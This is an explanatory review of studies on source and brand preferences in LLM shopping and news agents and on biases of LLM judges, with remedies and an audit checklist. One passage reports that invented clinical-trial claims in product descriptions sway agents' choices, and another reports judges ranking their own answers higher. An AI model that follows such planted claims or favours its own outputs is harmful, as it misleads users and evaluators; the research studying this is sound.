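Being disfavoured generally hurt a source more than being preferred helped it. When Qwen3.5-27B searched for products, a less suitable item from a neutral source beat a more suitable one from a disfavoured source in 72% of decided cases. A less suitable item from a preferred source beat a more suitable one from a neutral source in 29%.

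The 68% leaves out every case in which the agent selected both items or neither, so it doesn't mean that users received the worse item in two-thirds of searches. The preferred source also usually had the better item. When the agent selected just one item from a preferred and a disfavoured source, the preferred source had the more suitable item nearly four times in five. That share may be somewhat inflated, because an agent is more likely to select just one item when the better item also comes from the source it prefers.

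The analysis is also partly circular, because Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which sources an agent preferred and to count the inversions. If a source's items had an advantage that the requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions, that advantage would both make the source count as "preferred" and help its items win when inversions were counted.

### What errors by the matching judge would do

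All of these findings depend on Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts about which requirements each item met. Song and colleagues compared the verdicts with human annotations for 850 results. The model agreed with the annotators on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (85% to 86%). Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65 to 0.75 between the model and the annotators and 0.67 to 0.72 between annotators.

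That is respectable for a single requirement, but product requests in this sample had more than three requirements on average, so matching two products takes about seven verdicts. If each verdict is right 88% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven will be right for only about 41% of pairs. An agent had selected all the results in the sample, and the judge may make more or fewer errors on other results.

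Errors of this kind can look like a source preference, even if the judge makes them equally often for every source. Suppose 80% of source A's hotels and 40% of source B's offer breakfast, and the judge is right 88% of the time about both.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels that really offer breakfast | 80% | 40% |
| Share that really do, among those judged to offer it | 97% | 83% |
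| Share that really do, among those judged not to | 35% | 8% |

A's hotel is more likely to offer breakfast than the other hotel, even when both have the same verdict, whichever verdict that is. An agent that reads the extracts more accurately than the judge will therefore choose A more often, even if it ignores names. Song and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Among the twenty most frequent sources for each agent, those with higher preference scores also had items that met more requirements on average, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 depending on the type of search.

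The errors affect the inversions too, but probably not enough to explain them. Take an agent that ignores names, always picks the hotel that really offers breakfast, and chooses at random if both or neither do. When the judge labels only B's hotel as offering breakfast, this agent would pick A's 26% of the time. When the judge labels only A's that way, it would pick B's 6% of the time. So errors of this size would create a gap between the two inversion rates, but a much smaller one than the gap between 68% and 2%.

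### Hiding and swapping the source

Two further tests change only the information about the source. In the first, Song and colleagues gave 11 of the agents the same lists of results, but removed the web addresses and replaced every source name in the text with "the website". They then restored the addresses, followed by the names.

Restoring all this information raised the scores of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 percentage points and lowered those of disfavoured sources by 5.9. For nine of the 11 agents, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. Some preference remained when everything was hidden, which could come from real differences between the items, errors in the matching, or descriptions whose style reveals the source. Song and colleagues plot the remaining scores but don't give the numbers, so the 5.8 and 5.9 points are better read as the effect of the name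 than as a share of the whole preference.

The second test resembles Khan and colleagues' four prompts for Reuters and Newsweek, but uses real search results. The researchers took matched pairs of items, one from a preferred source and one from a disfavoured source, and removed the source names from the text. The agent had to choose one item from each pair. It saw each pair in both orders, once with the true web addresses and once with the addresses swapped. Each item therefore appeared equally often under both sources, so errors in the matching can't produce an effect.

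The table shows how many percentage points more often an item won with the preferred source's address than with the other one.

| Agent | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 (not significant) | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |

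For Llama 4 Maverick, an item won 82% of the time when it seemed to come from a preferred shop and 18% when it seemed to come from a disfavoured one. The difference was in the same direction for all 12 agents in all three types of search, but three of the hotel results weren't significant, and one of those was based on only 15 pairs.

This is the best evidence in the study that the name itself affects the choice. The effect sizes call for more caution, because the agent had to choose exactly one of two items, whereas in its own searches it could select several. The large effects for products may also come partly from pairs of a shop and a social media site, where the address is a useful clue to whether the user can buy the item.

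### How far the studies agree

Khan and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Song and colleagues each moved names between real items without changing the content, and the models' choices partly followed the names. The tasks were different (publishing an article, citing a passage and selecting a search result), so the finding doesn't depend on one kind of prompt. In each study, most models leaned in the same direction.

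A model can show a source preference without knowing the particular source. When Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models with invented sources, all of them preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". All the models also tended to side with newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. This fits GPT-4.1 Mini's indirect preference for sources with more followers.

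The studies are less clear about which models have the strongest preferences. Dai and colleagues found stronger preferences in the larger of two GPT-4o models and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models. Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in newer Qwen and Llama models. Their newest Qwen model is smaller than their oldest (27 billion parameters versus 32 billion), so size can't be the whole explanation.

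Effect sizes aren't comparable between the studies. Dai and colleagues averaged over all left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and a model could cite both passages, which keeps the index close to zero. Song and colleagues' swap test used only sources that each agent was known to prefer or disfavour, and allowed only one choice.

Repetition can also influence models' preferences, and these comparisons of real items don't isolate its effect. Schuster and colleagues found that models sided with a social media user's table over a government agency's when the user's table was repeated. They also tested whether the number of sources or the number of copies was responsible. When two users each had a copy of the table, the models' preference moved by an average of 34 percentage points. When a single copy carried both users' names, it moved by only 6, and the models still favoured the government.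 Two copies from the same user moved it by 30. Search results often contain the same product description or news agency report several times, so an agent could give a claim more weight because it has been copied, even if it would otherwise pass over the source.

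## Where source preferences come from and when they are errors

A model's preference for Walmart or Reuters could come from its pretraining data, from later training, or from assumptions that matter only when a listing leaves out information. Khan and colleagues say they did not determine the cause, but other experiments have tested parts of each explanation.

### Word association

A model might connect an outlet with the phrase "journalistic standards" if web pages often mention them together. Khan and colleagues tested this by counting the documents that contain both the phrase and an outlet's name in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

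This rules out only a crude version of the idea. A document that accuses an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards counts as much as one that praises it, so a count that separated praise from criticism might still predict the rankings. The training data of the twelve models are also not public, so Khan and colleagues had to use other collections that probably overlap with them.

Nor can word association with a particular name explain the preferences that Schuster and colleagues found among invented sources.

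### Later training

Developers train a model on huge amounts of text (pretraining), then train it further to give good answers. The two Llama models with very different preferences among political news outlets started from the same pretrained model and differ only in this later training. Meta trained one, and DeepSeek trained the other on the output of its own reasoning model. DeepSeek's version had weaker preferences among news outlets but a larger spread among research venues, 10.8 compared with 6.9 for Meta's.

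Comparing two finished models doesn't show which stage of training caused a difference between them, so Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, used three open models whose developer released a copy after each stage. Parikh had noticed that models tend to name one brand and recommend another. For example, they answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand but recommend Brooks. Across 102 models, the brand recommended most often differed from the brand named most often in 26 of 42 categories.

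Pretraining had already linked some of these brands to recommendations. One pretrained model, Tulu, completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, but completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. Training on example answers then changed the models' picks only a little.

The big shift came with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In the 26 categories, DPO raised the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models. The timing is less certain for one model, because its sampled answers shifted only at the next stage.

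Oddly, these brands hardly appear in the DPO data. In 260,000 pairs used for one family of models, Parikh found only four answers that gave the recommended brand in reply to a request for advice, three as the better answer in the pair and one as the worse. The same training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining and 67% after DPO.

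Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the judges, because other language models largely decided which answers counted as better in the training data. For Tulu, GPT-4o rated all of the answers. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from Tulu's pretrained version, DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). This is suggestive at best, because it covers one model and Parikh had to query a newer GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. If it holds up, a judge can pass on its brand preferences through ratings of answers about other subjects.

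### Creating a preference on purpose

Song and colleagues tested a more direct way that source preferences could arise. If one shop's products are usually the better ones in the training data, a model might learn to judge products by the shop's name instead of reading the listing.

Researchers trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 pairs of real products. One product in each pair met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the training always rewarded choosing that product. The researchers replaced the real shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. In one version of the training, Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of pairs. In other versions, it was on the better product in 50% or 20%.

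The models then chose between products that met the same requirements. Because names and positions were balanced, a model that ignored names would choose each shop half the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table shows the range of results.

| Share of training pairs in which the shop had the better product | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
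|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

A rate of 75% is a larger effect than it sounds. To reach it, a model that either follows the name or ignores it in each choice has to follow the name half the time.

Balanced training brought the existing preference for Amazon close to 50%, but Song and colleagues measured this only on shopping pairs much like the training pairs.

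So this kind of training can both create and remove a source preference. The experiment doesn't establish whether commercial models acquired theirs this way. Its models trained only on product choices, with a strong link between name and quality, while Parikh found hardly any brand comparisons in real DPO data. One of Song and colleagues' three models was a version of Tulu saved before its developer applied DPO. It already chose Amazon 58% to 63% of the time, so that preference must have come from pretraining or from the example answers.

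### When the price is missing

An assumption about a shop can matter most when the listing is incomplete. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find Star Wars children's clothing for under $50. Neither listing gave a price, and the agent chose Walmart's over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing".

To test how much such guesses matter, the researchers gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from a disfavoured shop. They then tried three changes, one at a time: adding the same suitable price to both listings, telling the model that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and telling it that the disfavoured shop is usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product.

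| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the address says nothing about price | Told the other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in all five models but didn't remove it in any. Guesses about price seem to explain most of Tulu's preference but very little of Qwen's. The rest could come from assumptions about other things, such as delivery or returns, or from the products themselves, because each product seems to have been paired with the same shop throughout this test. Adding the price may also have reduced the preference partly by making social media posts look more like offers.

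Telling the models that the address does not indicate price had almost no effect. Qwen showed little effect to begin with, but the instruction changed Tulu's rate by only 0.1 points, while adding the price changed it by 28. The instruction to ignore outlets' reputations in the AllSides test failed similarly.

Telling the models that the other shop is usually cheap lowered the rate by 7 to 23 points. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that replacing an assumption works better than denying it. The result is weaker evidence about what causes the preference, because praising the other shop would help it whatever the cause. The method also requires knowing which shop a model disfavours, and the claim about that shop's prices may be false.

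### Reputation as evidence

It can be reasonable for an agent to guess from a shop's name. Suppose a user wants a machine-washable shirt, and 70% of one shop's shirts are washable but only 50% of another's. If neither listing mentions washing, an agent that always chooses the first shop will be right 70% of the time, while one that alternates will be right 60% of the time. Always choosing the first shop would still be best if the shares were 51% and 50%, so an agent can be right to choose the same shop every time even when the difference in quality is very small.

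Once both listings show that the shirts are washable, the shop's name adds no information about that requirement. In the test with invented shops, Kelto's name predicted the better product during training, but the models kept favouring Kelto even when both products met the same requirements.

Agents can misread listings, so a shop's name may still be useful evidence after the agent has checked. Suppose the agent reads listings correctly 90% of the time, and concludes that the second shop's shirt is washable and the first shop's isn't. The second shirt then has a 90% chance of being washable and the first only 21%, despite the first shop's better record. The agent should choose by the shops' records only if it reads listings correctly less than about 60% of the time.

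Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that models used brands largely as a tiebreaker. Three models chose from ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the ratings, prices and descriptions were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand had clearly better figures, the real brand won less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that, on average, an advantage of 0.075 stars was enough for an invented brand to win half the time, but the models differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

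The inversions in real searches, where agents chose a less suitable item from a preferred source, are harder to defend. They make sense only if the agents read very poorly or the source's name carried information that the requirements left out, such as whether the user could buy the item. Names may have mattered more in Song and colleagues' study because the agents had to find the difference between items in short extracts, while Chu and Hou's products differed in numbers that a model can easily compare.

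Readers often can't tell from the text alone whether a news article is accurate. An invented quotation looks just like a real one, so an outlet's record is useful evidence even when two articles are equally well written. But the models have to be right about that record, and their credibility ratings agreed only moderately with experts' ratings.

### Statistical and taste-based discrimination

Economists draw a similar distinction when they study hiring. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group even though they are as productive as others. In statistical discrimination, a theory Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, the employer cares only about productivity but can't observe it well, so they use group membership as a clue. For a language model, the counterpart of a taste would be a preference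 that remains when the model has all the relevant information. This needn't mean that the model likes or dislikes anything.

A preference can also rest on a false belief. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, had people act as employers and offer wages to workers who had answered a set of questions. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. They believed that the Americans had done much worse, and they adjusted their offers after seeing the true averages. The usual analysis would instead attribute the lower offers to a taste for hiring Indians.

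Bohren and colleagues recommend telling these causes apart by changing how much information people have, asking them what they believe, or correcting their beliefs. Adding a price to both listings changes the information, and the results suggest that part of the preference was statistical in all five models. Asking a model which source is more credible is a way of asking for its beliefs, though its answer doesn't always match its choices.

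None of these studies corrected the models' beliefs with accurate figures, such as the shops' real average prices. Without that test, we can't tell whether the preference that remained after Song and colleagues added the price was a taste, an accurate belief about something other than price, or a mistaken belief.

Most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favored newspapers from the place in question over newspapers from elsewhere, which is reasonable if local reporters know the area better. Most also slightly favored women over men, and it is hard to see why a person's sex would matter on a question such as the height of a building. Ranking outlets differently when given their founding years than when given their ages can't follow from accurate beliefs, because both give the same information.

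### The case against relying on reputation

Even an accurate belief about a shop's average can be unfair to individual products. If 70% of the first shop's shirts and 50% of the second's are washable, only the second shop's shirt will be washable in 15% of pairs, and an agent that always chooses the first shop will get all of these wrong. The second shop will sell nothing through this agent, and making better shirts won't help if the agent chooses by the shop's name alone.

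Reputation can also preserve the advantage of names that are already known. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes "learning traps", in which employers rarely hire from a group and so never learn how good its members are. In some models the early disadvantage corrects itself, while in others it grows. Something similar could happen if developers train new agents on the choices of old ones, a risk that Song and colleagues raise but don't measure.

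Competition between agents may not solve this. A classic objection to Becker's theory is that unprejudiced employers should make more money and eventually take over the market. But users can switch to a fairer agent only if one exists and they notice that their current agent is passing over better products. Song and colleagues' twelve agents largely agreed on which sources to favour, and a user who sees only the chosen product has little reason to suspect that a better one was passed over.

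The third problem is impersonation. If a name wins sales by itself, other sellers have a reason to imitate it. But ignoring names is also risky, because sellers can fake other evidence too. When Chu and Hou added claims such as invented clinical trials to an unknown brand's description, its win rate rose from about 4% to 73%. When all nine unknown brands made such claims, the models chose the real brand 94% of the time. A known name gave some protection against false claims here, provided the name was genuine.

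Economists sometimes call statistical discrimination "efficient" because it makes the best use of limited information. Onuchic points out that employers can often choose how they learn about workers, so the limits aren't always fixed. The limits on shopping agents aren't always fixed either. Song and colleagues' agents couldn't open any of the pages they found, but an agent that can open them could look up a price instead of guessing it from Walmart's reputation.

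## Ways to correct a judge's verdicts

Rebalanced training can weaken a model's preference for a name. Most people who use a judge can't retrain it, but they can change what they show it, how many times they query it and how they process its answers.

### Swapping the order

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B, so that an unbiased judge would choose A with log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of 0.4. The actual judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first.

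| Order | Log-odds for A | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 77% |
| A second | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 40% |
| No position bias | 0.4 | 60% |

A's win rate averages 58% over the two orders, close to the unbiased 60%. It falls a little short because the bonus raises A's chances by 17 points in one order and lowers them by 20 in the other. A tester who can read the judge's probabilities can average the log-odds instead, which gives exactly 0.4. Larger bonuses lower the average win rate further. With a bonus of 3, it falls to 52%, so A still leads, but the tester needs far more pairs to detect the lead.

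Many evaluators keep a verdict only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. If the two verdicts in this example vary independently, 55% of pairs become ties and A wins 69% of the rest. Dropping the ties therefore overstates A's lead.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a bonus tied to the answer rather than its position. A judge that adds 0.8 to the longer answer, or to the one labelled Reuters, will do so in both orders.

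### Repeated runs and juries

Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random variation in one judge. A jury of different judges should also cancel some individual errors, if the judges err on different items. When three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34% of items and exactly two on 44%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

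Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had given their own answer, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common one. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

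$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar data sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

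However, Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking all nine against the human labels. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was still better than a judge picked at random. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the pairs came from the group on which people disagreed most.

Judges from the same model family share more errors than judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed each of its members.

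Repeated runs of one judge share even more errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations between runs of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs out of 419. If the votes had been independent, using three would have lowered its accuracy to 44%, because a majority vote amplifies the more common verdict and this judge was wrong more often than right.

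### Tests that compare several remedies

Gu and colleagues tried several remedies on the now outdated GPT-3.5-turbo, with the human preferences they had used to compare judge models.

| Method | Agreement with people | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 54.7% | 68.8% |
| Verdict with an explanation | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| Majority of five runs | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Vote with GPT-4-turbo and Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |
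| Vote with GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-8B | 57.7% | 32.3% |

Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts made it slightly more consistent but didn't raise its agreement with people. This voting couldn't have changed much, because the models ran at temperature 0, where repeated verdicts hardly differ. Asking for an explanation lowered both consistency and agreement. The three-model votes agreed with people more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but GPT-4-turbo alone did better on both measures.

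Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, on five newer judges from April to June 2025. The most successful strategy combined scoring on five criteria with step-by-step reasoning, and ran the judge once with the two answers in each order. The table shows agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapping | Step by step | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
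| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Soumik made twenty such comparisons with the baseline, so about one would look significant by chance. The combination's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 (11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points) remain significant after correction for this. Claude's gain of about 7 points from step-by-step reasoning remains significant in Soumik's regression but not in a simpler paired test. This is probably why the paper reports three significant gains after correction in some places and two in others.

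Swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar, the set of pairs in which the worse answer often looks attractive. The drop was 11 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama. Soumik concludes that swapping throws away correct verdicts and advises against it for such data.

The scoring method could explain this loss. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, but LLMBar has no ties, so when the judge contradicts itself after the answers are swapped, the resulting tie counts as an error. On those pairs the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single verdict would have been right only half the time. Giving half credit for ties would cancel the loss on average.

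Step-by-step reasoning did not have this drawback, and it raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. It also weakened the preference for formatted text in Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it led GPT-4o, which had been neutral about length, to favour longer answers, with a bias score of +0.26. None of the strategies reduced the preference for length in every judge.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested two further remedies: warning the judge about a bias beforehand and having it critique its own verdict afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79% of the time when invented citations were added to the wrong answers. A warning raised this to 91% and a critique to 84%. Across three models and seven biases, the critique helped in 20 of 21 cases.

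These gains may be overstated. The answer with the added citations was always the wrong one, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. A fair test also needs pairs in which the citation is genuine and the answer is correct. In addition, the critique prompt named the bias to look for. When it mentioned only "any systematic bias", accuracy on the citation test rose to just 81%.

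### Hiding the names

Blind evaluation removes label effects like those that Chae and colleagues measured, but a judge may still favour its own answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

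Some of this is arithmetic, because a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. If every judge raises its own answer by 1.07 places, each also lowers the others' answers by an average of 0.15 places, and the two effects add up to 1.22. Naming the models on 200 of the questions reduced the bias by only 0.09 places.

A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. A model whose training rewarded thorough answers will tend both to write them and to rank them highly. Vossler and colleagues therefore discard each judge's marks for models from its own family, which removes the direct benefit of self-preference whatever its cause.

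*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) argues that how researchers frame a problem and define their contribution may also reveal who they are, especially if a reviewer already has a few candidates in mind. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes locking in judges' scores on a blockchain before anyone reveals which model wrote what. This would prove that the scores came first, but the paper acknowledges that a judge could still infer the author from the style.

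Hiding names is impossible in direct evaluation, where the judge has no other information. In a product search, hiding names also prevents the judge from using the shop's record to infer details missing from the listing.

### Correcting the result with human labels

Evaluators can also leave the verdicts as they are, measure the judge's errors on a sample with human labels, and correct the final figure. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the observed pass rate $p$ includes the good answers that the judge passes and the bad ones that it lets through:

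$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 in a paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the formula corrects an observed pass rate of 70% to 0.5/0.7, or 71%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. It corrects an observed 30% to 14%. This judge's raw pass rates shrink any true difference between models to 70% of its size.

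The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every source. Suppose it is more lenient to one source, so its specificity for that source is only 0.65. The same observed 70% then becomes 0.35/0.55, or 64%. An evaluator who had measured the judge's errors only on other sources would report 71% for both and miss a difference of nearly eight points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges made far more errors on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

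| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong result worse, and the confidence intervals did not show the error. With separate error rates, the intervals were too wide to be useful, running from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large. Prediction-powered inference starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's pass rate differs between that sample and the full set. It correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated the lead.

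Fiedler recommends first calculating $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model. A judge that passes good and bad answers equally often has a $J$ of 0. The correction formula divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies every error. When $J$ differs between models, they shouldn't share a correction. This check can miss problems, though. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the two models were practically tied.

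The correction also needs many labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that, for a judge with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity and an observed pass rate of 30%, an interval less than ten points wide takes about 200 labelled answers, however many verdicts the judge gives. Those labels could instead be used to estimate the pass rate directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected verdicts to be able to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition for this, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

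Other methods get more out of the same labels. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a refined form of prediction-powered inference more efficient than the formula. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) presents a method that needs far fewer labels because it uses the judge's graded scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. But when the share of good answers in the labelled sample was much higher or lower than in the test set, this method's estimates were off by 14 points, while the formula's were off by less than one.

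Corrected estimates of rare outcomes are especially sensitive to the number of errors the judge makes on the labelled sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On a labelled sample, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With these error rates, if the judge classified 10% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 8%. If it had made six errors on the dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected share would be 4.5%. The study includes this uncertainty in its intervals, but it also has to assume that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

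The correction works for rankings of entities only if people can establish the right answer, so it can't be used for questions such as which newspaper has higher standards.

### An audit for published rankings

Google advises companies to repeat runs, compare judges with experts using chance-corrected measures, and use at least two different models, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. A ranking of newspapers, journals or shops needs further checks, and the automatic ones are cheap. Soumik estimates that judging one pair in both orders with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a tenth of a cent, so judging all 1,770 pairs of sixty outlets would cost less than two dollars.

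1. **Define the question.** State the criterion, how you chose the entities, and whether the judge saw only names or also articles, papers or listings. Publish the exact prompt, model version and settings.
2. **Keep the raw answers.** Report ties, refusals and answers the program couldn't read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that letting judges debate raised accuracy by up to 32 points, but its program had counted unreadable first answers as votes for A and kept no record of how many there were.
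3. **Test consistency.** Ask about every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. Repeat a sample with a reworded prompt, and again with a tie option.
4. **Test the names.** Replace full names with web addresses or handles. If the judge reads items, run it with the true names, with no names and with swapped names, and publish all three rankings.
5. **Check against people or records.** Include some questions with known answers. Report kappa as well as raw agreement, and give sensitivity and specificity separately for the main groups of entities, such as left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.
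6. **Use a judge from another developer.** Where you know the right answers, report how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Don't present agreement between them as independent confirmation.
7. **Publish ranges of places.** Say which sources of uncertainty they include. If a check fails, weaken the claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result.
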